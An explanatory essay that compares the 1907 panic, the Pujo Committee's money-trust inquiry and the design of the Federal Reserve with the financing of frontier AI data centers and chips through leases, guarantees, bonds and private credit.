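# The Pujo Committee, the Federal Reserve and the financing of frontier AI compute

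## The panic of 1907, the money trust inquiry and AI compute bought on credit

In 1912 and 1913 the Pujo Committee, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, investigated whether a handful of New York financiers, whom critics called the money trust, controlled the supply of large-scale credit in the United States. Its chairman was Arsène Pujo, a Democrat from Louisiana. In February 1913 the committee reported that control over credit had become concentrated. Ten months later Congress created the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The Federal Reserve was mainly a response to the complaint that even banks with good assets could not get cash in a panic, although popular accounts often present it as the remedy for the concentration the committee found.

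Both complaints have a modern counterpart in frontier compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. Much of the money for it comes from a few very large technology companies and from investment funds, and a good deal of it is borrowed. One worry is that these companies and funds can decide who gets to build, and another is that losses will spread if the borrowers fail. Comparing how a bank worked in 1907 with how a data center is financed now helps show how far the older history applies to either worry.

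### Banks, reserves and underwriters in 1907

A bank took deposits that customers could withdraw in cash on any day, kept part of the cash as a reserve and lent out the rest. At national banks, which held federal charters, reserves were about 25 percent of deposits, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907*. That is plenty on an ordinary day, but if most depositors come at once, no bank can pay them, however good its loans, because the borrowers do not have to repay until later. A bank has a liquidity problem if its assets exceed its debts but it cannot raise cash in time. It has a solvency problem if its assets are worth less than its debts, and then an emergency loan only postpones the loss. Depositors waiting to withdraw their money cannot tell which problem their bank has.

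Country banks kept a large part of their reserves in New York, and the law encouraged them to. *The Panic of 1907* (Tallman 2012) explains that a bank in the interior could count its deposit at a New York national bank toward its own required reserve. Unlike cash in the vault, the deposit also earned interest. The New York banks lent much of this money to stockbrokers as call loans, which were secured by shares and which the lender could demand back at short notice. A single bank that needed cash could call in its loans fairly easily, because another lender would usually take them over. When all the banks called in their loans at once, there was no other lender, so brokers had to sell shares into a falling market, and the collateral lost value just as the banks came to rely on it.

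A similar strain came every autumn, when farmers needed cash to harvest and ship their crops, country banks drew down their New York balances, and interest rates jumped. Reformers wanted an elastic currency, a money supply that could expand when demand for cash rose.

Railroads and steel companies, by contrast, needed sums too large for one bank to lend, so they sold bonds and shares through an underwriter. An underwriter was a banking house that either bought the whole issue at an agreed price and resold it to investors, or promised to buy whatever investors did not. The company was certain to get its money, while the underwriter earned the margin and bore the risk that the securities would not sell. J. P. Morgan & Co. was the leading underwriter. An underwriter needed little money of its own if it could sell the securities to banks and insurers that had plenty. This gave rise to the idea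 of "control of credit", the power to decide whether a large enterprise can raise money at all, regardless of who owns the money.

### The panic

The panic of 1907 centered on trust companies, which held state charters and competed with banks for deposits under lighter rules. Unlike national banks, they could own real estate and shares directly, and they kept cash of only about 5 percent of deposits. They also made loans to stockbrokers that no one else could legally make. According to Federal Reserve History, a trust would lend to a broker without collateral at the start of a trade. The broker bought shares, pledged them to a national bank for a call loan, and repaid the trust by the end of the day.

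The trusts had no one to borrow from in an emergency. A lender of last resort lends to solvent borrowers against good collateral when no one else will. The closest thing to one was the New York Clearing House, the association through which the city's banks settled checks with one another, and it lent to its members. Trust companies had been free to join in 1903, but the Clearing House wanted them to hold a 10 percent cash reserve, which Tallman reports they thought too costly.

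Two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles W. Morse, tried to buy so much United Copper stock that other traders would have to pay their price. This attempt to corner the stock failed on October 16, 1907, and depositors ran on the banks the two men controlled. The Clearing House examined those that were its members, forced Heinze and Morse out, lent the banks money and declared them solvent. The runs on these banks then died down.

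Knickerbocker Trust, one of the city's largest trust companies, had no such protection. Its president was an associate of Morse, and a run began on October 18. Three days later the National Bank of Commerce announced that it would stop settling Knickerbocker's checks. The Clearing House turned down a request for a loan because Knickerbocker was not a member. The request then went to J. P. Morgan, who sent a young banker, Benjamin Strong, to inspect the books. Strong did not have enough time to determine whether the trust was solvent, and Morgan refused to lend. Knickerbocker closed on October 22 after paying out nearly $8 million.

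The trust may well have been solvent. Tallman finds no clear evidence that it was insolvent, and it reopened in March 1908 with $2.4 million of new capital. The historian Elmus Wicker, whose work Tallman surveys, thinks that letting it fail was a mistake and probably the reason the panic became so severe.

The rate on call loans rose from 9.5 percent to 70 percent on the day Knickerbocker closed and to 100 percent two days later. Morgan now changed course, and on October 23 he arranged cash from the Clearing House banks for the Trust Company of America, where the run was worst. The next day the US Treasury deposited $25 million in New York's national banks, and Morgan raised money to keep stock exchange brokers in business. On October 26 the Clearing House began issuing loan certificates, a form of short-term debt that members had to accept from one another in place of cash, and its banks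 restricted cash withdrawals by the public. In early November the stronger trust companies put up $25 million for the weaker ones.

New York's trust companies lost more than 36 percent of their deposits between August and December, while deposits at the city's national banks rose. A recession had already begun in May. Liberty Street Economics' *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016), from economists in the Federal Reserve system, puts the total fall in real GDP at more than 10 percent, about twice that of 2007–08. Morgan's rescue had partly worked, but it depended on one private banker's willingness to act and his guess, made in a few hours, about who deserved help.

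### From the panic to the Clayton Act

The dates of the banking legislation below come from Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*. The dates of the hearings come from the committee's own *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1913).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1907 | Runs on New York trust companies set off the panic. |
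| May 30, 1908 | Congress passes the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, which provides for emergency currency and creates the National Monetary Commission under Senator Nelson Aldrich. |
| November 1910 | Aldrich, a Treasury official and a few Wall Street bankers meet secretly on Jekyll Island, Georgia, to draft a plan for a central bank. |
| January 1911 | Aldrich unveils the plan. It reaches Congress in 1912 and stalls. |
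| May 16, 1912 | The Pujo Committee examines its first witnesses. |
| June 13, 1912 | The committee suspends its hearings until after the presidential election, which Woodrow Wilson wins in November. |
| December 9, 1912 | Hearings resume. They run until February 24, 1913. |
| February 28, 1913 | The committee submits its report. |
| December 23, 1913 | Wilson signs the Federal Reserve Act. |
| October 15, 1914 | Wilson signs the Clayton Antitrust Act. |
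| Late 1914 | The twelve Federal Reserve Banks open. |

Work on a central bank began in response to the shortage of cash in 1907 and was four years old when Pujo's first witness testified, so the inquiry cannot have been its origin. The suspicion of Wall Street behind the inquiry did affect the result, since Aldrich's plan failed largely because members of Congress thought it gave bankers too much power. The Clayton Act is closer to what the committee was investigating. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the law acted against interlocking directorates, among other things. In an interlocking directorate, the same person or firm is represented on the boards of several companies.

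Historians also disagree about whether the panic showed that the country needed a central bank. Tallman thinks it offers no compelling evidence of that. Trust companies came through relatively well in Chicago, where they belonged to the clearing house. The emergency currency of 1908 also apparently headed off another panic in 1914, as Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued.

### How one data center gets its money

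River Bend, a data center campus under construction in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, is a fairly typical project of the current boom, though more of its terms are public than is usual. Its developer, Hut 8, secures the site and the power and has the building put up. Hut 8 also runs bitcoin mining sites.

The first step was a lease, which Hut 8 (2025) announced in December 2025. Fluidstack agreed to rent 245 megawatts of computing capacity for 15 years, for a total of $7.0 billion. Fluidstack is a neocloud, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, and New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8’s Louisiana data center* identifies the AI developer behind it as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays the property's running costs, such as taxes and insurance, on top of the rent. A long lease has much the same effect as a take-or-pay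 contract, a promise to pay for capacity whether or not it is used, so the tenant still owes the rent if demand for AI disappoints.

A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay if the debtor does not. Google, one of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), has guaranteed Fluidstack's lease payments for the full 15 years. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), such backing matters to lenders because AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have no public credit rating and could not support borrowing on this scale alone. They therefore rent a hyperscaler's computers and, in effect, its creditworthiness.

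With the lease and the guarantee in place, Hut 8 could borrow. It did so through Hut 8 DC LLC, a special purpose vehicle, which is a separate company set up to own one project and carry its debt. The law firm Cahill (2026) describes it as an indirect wholly owned subsidiary. The original plan was a construction loan from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs for up to 85 percent of the cost. Instead, a $3.25 billion bond issue closed on April 30, 2026, paying 6.192 percent a year until 2042 (Hut 8, 2026). Cahill acted for the "initial purchasers", firms that, like underwriters, buy the notes from the issuer and resell them. The notes went to large institutions in a private sale.

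Interest on the notes comes to about $200 million in a full year, against the average of $454 million a year that Hut 8 expects to clear from the lease. The rent also has to repay the principal, so that nothing is left to refinance when the notes mature. According to Milbank (2026), another law firm, the notes cover 95 percent of the project's cost, a record for a bond of this type. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Hut 8* that about $184 million of the proceeds reimbursed Hut 8 for money it had already put in. The lenders have a claim only on the vehicle, as the notes are "without recourse to Hut 8" (Hut 8, 2026).

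All this pays for a building and its substation but not the chips, which cost more. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus needs about $2.6 billion for the building and power supply and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. For River Bend's 245 megawatts, that scales to roughly $3.2 billion and $6.9 billion. The first figure is consistent with the size of the notes, and the total is consistent with the $10 billion headline figure in Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*.

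Other projects arrange the same parts differently. Fortune (2025) reported that Blue Owl, a private credit firm, owns 80 percent of Hyperion, Meta's much larger campus, also in Louisiana. Private credit means loans made by investment funds and insurers outside banks and public bond markets. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that it will supply about 70 percent of the sector's debt through 2028. Meta is Hyperion's tenant, and its leases run for only four years at a time because it wanted the freedom to leave. To reassure the lenders, Meta added a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at a later date. Meta describes the guarantee as a capped payment that applies if it gives up a lease within the first 16 years. Van Nieuwerburgh counts five consecutive leases, so the guarantee covers every date on which Meta could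 leave early.

Companies are still signing deals like these. On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed frontier AI developer.

### Who can refuse, and who loses

The first question to ask about both Knickerbocker Trust and River Bend is who could refuse credit. Knickerbocker asked the Clearing House and then Morgan, and after both refused it had no one else to ask. At River Bend, the bond buyers could have refused, and so could Google, whose guarantee made the lease good enough to borrow against. Whether either refusal would have stopped the project depends on how many other lenders and guarantors would have taken their place.

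Who bears a loss at River Bend depends on its cause. If Anthropic no longer wants the capacity, Fluidstack still owes the rent, and if Fluidstack cannot pay, Google must. If construction goes badly wrong before there is any rent for Google to guarantee, Hut 8 loses the small share of the cost it funded, and the bondholders probably lose most of the rest. If the building is obsolete by 2042, the bondholders should already have been repaid, and Hut 8 bears the loss. None of these parties is a depositor who can withdraw cash on demand.

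## What the Federal Reserve Act fixed and what it left alone

In 1912 the House Committee on Banking and Currency had two subcommittees working on finance. Pujo's investigated the concentration of credit, while another, under Carter Glass of Virginia, worked on the currency. Their work is easy to confuse because they shared a parent committee.

In its report to the U.S. House of Representatives, the Pujo Committee left currency law to the other subcommittee, to avoid duplicate work and a conflict of authority. But the committee did write that the reserve laws and the alleged defects of the currency had "no appreciable effect" on the concentration of control.

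People close to the two inquiries later disputed who deserved credit for the Act. Samuel Untermyer, who had been the Pujo Committee's counsel and had questioned most of its witnesses, wrote *Who Is Entitled to the Credit for the Federal Reserve Act?* (1927) in reply to a series of newspaper articles by Glass. Their dispute over authorship does not establish which problem the law addressed.

Some witnesses disagreed with the committee and blamed the concentration largely on the reserve laws, which let country banks keep up to three-fifths of their required reserves with banks in New York and other large cities. On this view, a better reserve law would shrink the money trust by returning those reserves to the country banks.

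The committee answered that the money would go to New York anyway, because it earned more there. On November 1, 1912, out-of-town banks had $240 million in outstanding stock-exchange loans that 32 New York banks had placed directly for them, in addition to the $483 million they had on deposit with those banks. The committee thought that if Congress wanted the money to stay at home, it should limit the share of its resources that any bank could lend against stock-exchange collateral.

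The $240 million is good evidence that banks were seeking a return, since a loan to a stockbroker did not count toward anyone's required reserve. But the reserve law may still have mattered. The committee admitted that it did not know how much of the $483 million consisted of reserves. It also believed that J. P. Morgan & Co. and its allies could block any enterprise that needed $10 million or more, largely through their influence over the banks and insurers that held the public's savings. If so, a law that increased New York's deposits would have added to their power.

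Still, the witnesses and the committee had different worries. The committee distinguished the amount of money in a city from control of that money, and studied only control. A new reserve law could move deposits from New York to St. Louis without changing which bankers sat on which boards or how underwriters divided a bond issue.

### Emergency lending by competitors

Before 1914, a bank's only organized source of help in a panic was its local clearing house, which issued loan certificates. In New York, a member bank left securities with a small committee of bankers in exchange for certificates, and got the securities back when it paid off the certificates. In the meantime, it could save its cash for depositors. Clearing houses across the country issued more than $250 million of certificates in 1907, including $101 million in New York between late October and late December. In some cities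 the certificates also circulated among the public, although no law authorized them.

This worked fairly well as a substitute for cash, but the banks that ran it decided which of their competitors could join. New York's association had the legal standing of a private club. To join, a bank needed $1 million of capital and the votes of three-quarters of the members. Smaller banks had to settle their checks through a member, which could drop them at short notice.

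The Oriental Bank, a member, performed this service for two Brooklyn banks. In October 1907 the clearing-house committee told it to stop. The Oriental's president testified to the U.S. House of Representatives committee that he protested, and that he understood the two could continue if each raised its balance at the Oriental to $500,000. One did so and the other came close. The clearing-house committee insisted anyway, the Oriental sent the notices, and both banks closed within a day or two.

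Another member, the Mechanics and Traders Bank, had about $12 million in deposits and applied for certificates during the panic. The ten bankers who decided on such requests included the president and vice president of the Corn Exchange Bank, which competed with the Mechanics and Traders from nearby branches in three parts of the city. The Mechanics and Traders received $2.1 million of certificates against collateral with a face value of almost $6.4 million.

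In January 1908, with the panic over, the clearing-house committee told the Mechanics and Traders, the Oriental and two other banks to retire their certificates. The newspapers printed the notice, depositors ran on the banks, and all four closed. The Mechanics and Traders repaid the association in full within 40 days. Several years later the Corn Exchange took over at least one of that bank's branches. The Pujo Committee described the Oriental as "absolutely solvent". A. B. Hepburn, the chairman of Chase National Bank and a member of the clearing-house committee, had been away at the time and called the notice "a mistake".

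None of this proves favoritism. The Mechanics and Traders did get its loan, and the Pujo Committee said it was not accusing the two Corn Exchange officers of seeking an advantage. It objected to any banker having to decide whether a competitor survives, when the competitor has no right of appeal. It recommended that clearing houses keep issuing certificates until Congress provided something better, but that the government control their issue and retirement. The money trust inquiry and currency reform overlapped here, because a few private bankers did control credit, if only in an emergency.

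### Who would run the central bank

Senator Aldrich's plan would have enlarged the clearing-house arrangement and made it permanent. It proposed a National Reserve Association with fifteen branches. Member banks would have owned the association and elected most of its directors, directly or through the branches. A few federal officials would have had seats, and the President would have chosen the governor from the directors' list.

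The Federal Reserve Act kept much of Aldrich's plan, including regional institutions owned by banks and a currency backed by short-term business loans, but it changed who was in charge. It created twelve Federal Reserve Banks, each with its own district, capital and directors, instead of the single association Aldrich had proposed. National banks had to join the System and buy stock in their Reserve Bank. State banks and trust companies could join if they met the conditions.

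Each Reserve Bank had nine directors in three classes:

- **Class A:** three directors whom the member banks elected to represent them, usually bankers.
- **Class B:** three directors whom the member banks also elected, but who had to work in commerce, agriculture or industry and could not be bank officers, directors or employees.
- **Class C:** three directors whom the Federal Reserve Board in Washington appointed. They could not even own bank stock, and one of them served as chairman.

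The voting rules mattered as much as the classes of directors. The Act divided each district's member banks into large, medium and small groups, and each group elected one Class A and one Class B director. Owning more stock brought no extra votes, so the biggest New York banks could not choose the New York board by themselves.

The seven-member Federal Reserve Board supervised the twelve reserve banks. The Secretary of the Treasury and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, sat on it by virtue of their offices. The President appointed the other five members, with the Senate's consent, for ten-year terms. Bankers had asked for seats on the Board, but Wilson refused. They got a Federal Advisory Council, with one member from each district, which could only advise the Board.

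This was a real change from the clearing house, where the lenders answered only to one another. It is harder to say how much power the bankers lost. Member banks still elected six of the nine directors at each Reserve Bank, and the directors chose the officer who ran it. In New York they chose Benjamin Strong, the young banker whom Morgan had sent to inspect Knickerbocker's books in 1907. Strong came from Bankers Trust, which the Pujo Committee had placed in the inner group of the money trust. He became the most influential official in the System and remained so until his death in 1928.

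### Which loans counted, and who could borrow

According to its long title, reprinted in Agger's *Organized Banking*, the Act was meant to establish the Reserve Banks, furnish an elastic currency, provide a way of rediscounting commercial paper and supervise banking more effectively. Commercial paper here means short-term promises to pay that arise from ordinary business.

Rediscounting worked roughly as follows. A grain merchant borrowed from a bank in September to buy a crop and signed a note due in 60 days. If the bank's depositors then wanted cash, the bank endorsed the note, which made it liable if the merchant did not pay, and took it to the Reserve Bank. The Reserve Bank paid the note's value, less interest, in new currency. In November the merchant sold the grain and repaid the loan, and the currency went back to the Reserve Bank. The money supply would grow at harvest time and shrink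 afterward, without banks having to call in their loans to stockbrokers.

A loan had to have an agricultural, industrial or commercial purpose to qualify. *National banking under the Federal Reserve System* gives a later text of the rule, which limits most paper to 90 days, requires a member bank's endorsement, and excludes loans for "carrying or trading in stocks, bonds, or other investment securities", apart from US government debt. The original Act allowed a limited amount of farm paper with terms of up to six months.

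Stock-market loans were excluded for two reasons. The first was the real bills doctrine, the leading theory of central banking at the time. It held that currency issued against goods on their way to market could not grow excessively, because the sale of the goods would retire it, while currency issued against shares had no such limit. The second reason was political. Critics of Wall Street did not want the country's pooled reserves to finance speculation, and the Pujo Committee had the same objection to the money that country banks sent to New York.

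The rule was weaker than it looks because it limited what a bank could rediscount at the Reserve Bank, but not how the bank used the proceeds. A New York bank could rediscount a merchant's note and lend the cash to a broker the same afternoon. The rule was also strict enough that a bank holding mostly brokers' loans would have had little to borrow against, even though those loans were at the center of the 1907 panic.

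Brokers, railroads, manufacturers and insurers could not borrow directly from a Reserve Bank. J. P. Morgan & Co., a private partnership, was also outside the System. Nonmember banks had no ordinary access, which left out most state banks and trust companies because few joined at first. Knickerbocker would have been eligible to apply for membership in 1914, but it had avoided the Clearing House because of the reserve requirement there and might well have avoided the Federal Reserve too.

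Congress acted on the complaint about reserves. The Act gave member banks three years to stop counting deposits at other banks toward their required reserves, and a 1917 amendment required them to keep all of those reserves at their Reserve Bank. The Pujo Committee had thought this part of the problem irrelevant to concentration.

Most of what the committee did recommend is missing from the Act:

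| Pujo Committee recommendation | Federal Reserve Act of 1913 |
|---|---|
| Government control of clearing-house certificates | Reserve Banks took over most of this emergency lending |
| No clearing-house rules on charges for out-of-town checks | Reserve Banks could clear checks, and the Board set charges for the checks they cleared |
| No rewards to bank officers for making loans | Adopted for member banks |
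| No shared directors among banks in the same community | Nothing; the Clayton Act took up the subject in 1914 |
| Official approval for mergers of national banks, with power to forbid undue concentration | Nothing |
| No underwriting by national banks | Nothing |
| No exclusive agreements between large companies and a banker to sell their securities | Nothing |
| Competitive bids for railroad securities | Nothing |

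The Federal Reserve Act addressed the committee's complaints about clearing houses more than its other complaints. It did almost nothing about control over long-term finance, which was central to the money trust charge. A railroad that needed $50 million in 1915 still had to go to an underwriter, and a Reserve Bank could not have bought its bonds or lent to it.

### Did the new system calm the money market?

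*Furnishing an Elastic Currency* (2018) describes the founders' aim as relieving the strain that recurred at seasonal peaks in the demand for cash and loans. They seem to have achieved that aim. After 1914, interest rates varied much less by season, as did the balances that national banks kept with correspondents, the big-city banks that held deposits and handled business for them.

Miron (1986), in *Financial Panics, the Seasonality of the Nominal Interest Rate*, went further, arguing that the Federal Reserve removed the seasonal swing by supplying more money when demand was high, and that this reduced the number of panics. For panics before 1914, he used a list by the economist Edwin Kemmerer, which has six major ones in the 19 years from 1890 to 1908, or a chance of 0.316 in any given year. If that chance had not changed, the probability of getting through the 14 years after 1914 without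 a major panic would have been about 0.005 (0.684^14), so luck is a very poor explanation for their absence.

The calculation's reliability depends on Kemmerer's list. Jalil (2015) built a new list in *A New History of Banking Panics in the United States, 1825–1929*. He searched the indexes of three financial newspapers for words such as "run" and "suspension" and read the matching articles. He classified an episode as a banking panic if it included a cluster of at least three banks with runs and suspensions, and as a major one if it also spread beyond one state and its neighbors and reached the front page.

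Jalil found seven major panics between 1825 and 1929, the last of them in 1907, and 20 smaller ones. One of the smaller ones was in New York City in January 1908, the month the Clearing House called in the Oriental's certificates. Of Kemmerer's 29 major and minor episodes, 21 included no banking panic. Many coincided with trouble in the stock market, which may be what Kemmerer was recording.

Jalil counts one major panic every 12.9 years before 1914. At that rate, Miron's calculation gives about a one-in-three chance of 14 years without a major panic even if nothing had improved. Smaller panics became more frequent, rising from one every six years before 1914 to one every three and a half years afterward. The record up to 1929 therefore provides very little evidence that the Federal Reserve made panics rarer.

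Jalil allows for a milder version of Miron's argument. Six of the seven major panics began in the spring or fall, when money was tight, and the seventh began in the last week of August and got worse in the fall. Smaller panics had no seasonal pattern. Perhaps a local run could start at any time but was more likely to become a national panic when the whole system was short of cash. In that case, an elastic currency would have helped, even if 15 years is too short to show it.

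In *Identifying the effects of a lender of last resort on financial markets*, Bernstein, Hughson and Weidenmier (2010) looked at prices instead of counting panics. They reasoned that a lender of last resort should matter most in September and October, when the harvest drained cash from New York. They compared those two months with the rest of the year, before and after the end of May 1908, when the Aldrich-Vreeland Act let banks issue emergency currency. The Reserve Banks opened more than six years later.

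The table gives the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures vary, in percentage points.

| | 1870–May 1908 | June 1908–1913 | June 1908–1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call loan rate, September and October | 6.84 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| Call loan rate, rest of year | 2.63 | 0.83 | 1.85 |
| Stock returns, September and October | 7.30 | 2.97 | 3.83 |
| Stock returns, rest of year | 5.80 | 3.74 | 4.68 |

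The volatility of the call loan rate in the harvest months fell by more than 70 percent, and the rate was no longer more volatile in those months than in the rest of the year. The average rate in September and October fell from 5.59 percent to 4.15 percent, while the average in other months hardly changed.

These effects are large, but they depend on a few bad years. When Bernstein and his coauthors left out all of 1873, 1884, 1890, 1893 and 1907, the harvest months before 1908 were no longer significantly more volatile than the rest of the year, though dropping any one of those years did not overturn the result. Starting the pre-reform period in 1879 instead of 1870 also reduces the figure of 6.84 to 3.24. The stock market result disappears with the older Cowles index, which the three economists think unsuitable because it averages each month's high and low prices. They interpret their findings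 to mean that a lender of last resort did little in an ordinary autumn and a great deal in a panic, as one would expect.

Whether the Federal Reserve deserves the credit is less certain, because most of the fall in volatility had happened by 1913, before it existed. Banks used the 1908 law only once, when war broke out in 1914, so the calm of the preceding years came either from knowing that help was available or from the lack of anything to panic about, and six autumns are too few to tell which. Bernstein and colleagues found that harvest-time volatility stayed low from 1915 to 1925, so the Federal Reserve at least continued the improvement.

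*The Lender of Last Resort* is more skeptical about the early Federal Reserve, arguing that the change came in gradually and had little immediate effect on money markets. It cites Friedman and Schwartz, who thought the 1908 law had done the job better. Seasonal swings in interest rates also faded in other countries around the same time, which is hard to attribute to an American law. The safest conclusion is probably that emergency currency helped and did not have to come from a central bank.

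The new reserve rules also did not end banks' dependence on one another. Member banks could no longer count New York deposits toward their required reserves, but banks still kept such deposits to earn interest and get help with payments. In the late 1920s, brokers were borrowing far more in New York than they had in 1907, much of it from corporations and other nonbank lenders. The Pujo Committee had correctly predicted that no currency system would stop money from going where it earned the most.

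### The failures of 1930 to 1933 and the redesign

The studies of the early Federal Reserve stop in the 1920s because the Fed, as lender of last resort, did not prevent some 9,000 American banks from suspending business between 1930 and 1933. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their result would not hold if they included the Great Depression.

Most of the banks that failed had never joined the System, so they were in much the same position as Knickerbocker. Even a member bank with sound mortgages and corporate bonds could run out of the short-term commercial paper that its Reserve Bank accepted. The Board and the twelve Reserve Banks could also disagree about how much to lend or how many bonds to buy, and after Strong's death nobody could reliably bring them into line. Friedman and Schwartz thought this was an important reason for the System's passivity.

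Economists still disagree about how many of these failures the Federal Reserve could have prevented by lending more. Friedman and Schwartz thought panic had left many of the banks with a liquidity problem that the Federal Reserve could have solved. Others put more weight on falling farm prices, bad loans and collapsing bond values, which made banks insolvent. Both kinds of failure occurred, and in a long enough depression, illiquid banks become insolvent as they sell assets at whatever price they can get.

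The safety net may have made matters worse. In *Interbank Connections, Contagion and Bank Distress in the Great Depression*, Calomiris, Jaremski and Wheelock (2019) used data on deposits between banks and found that a bank was much more likely to close if its correspondent, the bank where it kept deposits, closed. They also found that after 1914 banks adjusted their cash and capital less to the risk of sudden withdrawals through this network. This behavior suggests that banks expected the Federal Reserve to deal with the risk, which is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Such an expectation would explain why the ties between banks proved so dangerous when the Federal Reserve's help did not arrive.

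Congress rebuilt the System in stages:

- **February 1932:** Reserve Banks could lend to members that had run out of eligible paper, against other satisfactory assets and at a higher rate. The power was temporary at first.
- **July 1932:** In unusual circumstances, Reserve Banks could lend to businesses and individuals who could not get credit elsewhere, a power that later emergency programs would build on.
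- **1933:** Federal deposit insurance gave small depositors much less reason to run. The same law restricted underwriting by banks, twenty years after the Pujo Committee had recommended it.
- **1935:** A new Board of Governors replaced the old Board, without the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller. Its seven members received a majority on the committee that decides on purchases and sales of government bonds, where five Reserve Bank officials also sit. Lending against any satisfactory asset became permanent.

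These changes largely corrected the 1913 design. They widened the range of collateral, moved power from the regional banks to a public board and gave depositors protection that did not depend on anyone's decision during a run. Apart from the rule on underwriting, they did little to change who could raise long-term capital.

### Choices in the design of a lender

A lender of last resort can be useful without reducing anyone's control of credit. One for AI compute might help a solvent neocloud survive a bad month, but the neocloud would still need a hyperscaler's guarantee or a private credit fund's approval to build its next data center. The lender could also strengthen the existing financiers, since investors would pay more for the debt of companies with access to it. A government worried about who gets to build would need rules aimed at the financiers, as the Pujo Committee recommended.

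The list of eligible borrowers and collateral matters more than it may seem to when it is drafted. Congress wrote the 1913 rules for banks that held 90-day trade bills, but by 1930 many troubled banks either had not joined the Federal Reserve System or held other assets. River Bend's notes run until 2042 and would have failed every part of the 1913 test. Widening the list to include longer-term assets has a drawback, because the longer an asset takes to pay off, the harder it is for a lender to tell quickly whether the borrower is solvent.

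The case of the Mechanics and Traders Bank bears most directly on who should decide, because the bank's competitors understood its assets best. Much the same would be true of frontier compute. Hyperscalers are best able to value a half-finished data center or a warehouse of used chips, but they might also want to own them. The framers of the Federal Reserve Act addressed this conflict by letting bankers elect directors and offer advice while keeping them off the national board. This kept the bankers' expertise available, although Strong's career suggests that a well-connected insider can have more influence than a formal majority of outsiders.

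A lender would also have to supervise the companies it might lend to. Companies that expect help have less reason to hold cash against a bad year, just as banks had less reason to after 1914. If the lender learns that a company is short of cash only when it asks for a loan, the lender will have just a few hours to judge the books, as Strong did at Knickerbocker.

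## Who finances frontier compute and whether they could block it

The Pujo Committee concluded that Morgan could block financings above $10 million. Frontier compute requires much larger sums. Scaling up Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a 200-megawatt campus gives about $41 billion for one gigawatt of buildings, power supply and chips, and the leading developers are contracting for several gigawatts each. Few organizations can pay that much alone, but that does not mean any of them could stop someone else from raising it.

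### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers pay for much of their expansion with their own cash. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. About 60 percent of that is for servers, according to S&P Global (2026), and Alphabet expects to spend more in 2027.

They also sell bonds. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) listed about $155 billion of cash and debt securities, but it had sold $51.8 billion of bonds in six months. The bonds were in six currencies, and some aren't due until 2126. Its long-term debt rose from $49 billion to $101 billion. The bonds are for general corporate purposes, so nobody can trace them to a particular data center. Bank loans matter much less to a company like this. Alphabet had drawn only $1.3 billion of its $11.7 billion in credit facilities.

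A hyperscaler can also lease data centers and leave the borrowing to the landlord. Alphabet has signed $85.2 billion of leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centers.

AI developers raise money by selling shares. Anthropic filed to list on the Nasdaq exchange in October 2026, and its registration statement (S-1) made its finances public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, of which it still has $131 billion.

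Private credit pays for many of the chips that developers lease. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, in special purpose vehicles arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the reported plan for one deal of about $36 billion, without confirmation that it closed. Under the plan, the vehicle borrows from investors, buys Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, supports their residual value for the senior noteholders, who get paid first.

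Some of this money comes from life insurance and retirement savings. Apollo owns the insurer Athene, and another investment firm, KKR, owns Global Atlantic. The Pujo Committee worried about bankers' influence over insurers, whereas these firms own their insurers outright.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invests in its customers and guarantees their obligations. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia had announced nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier developers. Its guarantees could cost it up to $108.5 billion, nearly all of it for one campus in Ohio that will house Nvidia chips leased to OpenAI.

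Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, mostly take part as shareholders and partners. Abu Dhabi's MGX and the asset manager BlackRock are founding partners in the AI Infrastructure Partnership, and funds from Singapore and Qatar have bought shares in Anthropic. Sovereign funds' share of the total financing is hard to estimate because their money often reaches a project through another manager's fund.

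Adding these figures together would count some money several times. An insurer might buy an Alphabet bond, Alphabet might use the cash to buy Anthropic shares, and Anthropic might spend it on Google's cloud services.

### Nvidia's plan to finance its customers

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Each would set up a financing platform for Nvidia's customers, and together the platforms would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors "over time". Nvidia gave no deadline, and the parties had yet to sign final agreements. Nvidia said separately that the $500 billion was neither a single fund nor a commitment to a single customer.

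A neocloud or AI developer that wants chips would bring its project to one of the platforms. The financier would examine the customer, the likely demand, the cash flow and what the chips might be worth later before deciding whether to finance it. The chips would serve as collateral, according to Gillespie (2026). In some cases Nvidia would also support their residual value, for up to 25 percent of a project. If Nvidia gave the maximum support to all $500 billion, its new exposure would be about $125 billion, more than its existing guarantees. Nvidia says it would decide project by project, so the actual exposure should be lower.

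The plan depends on lenders believing that chips hold their value. Nvidia points out that customers still use its A100 chip six years after launch, and that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. This is reasonable evidence, but the price rose during a shortage, and a lender needs to know the price several years from now, when more chips will be available.

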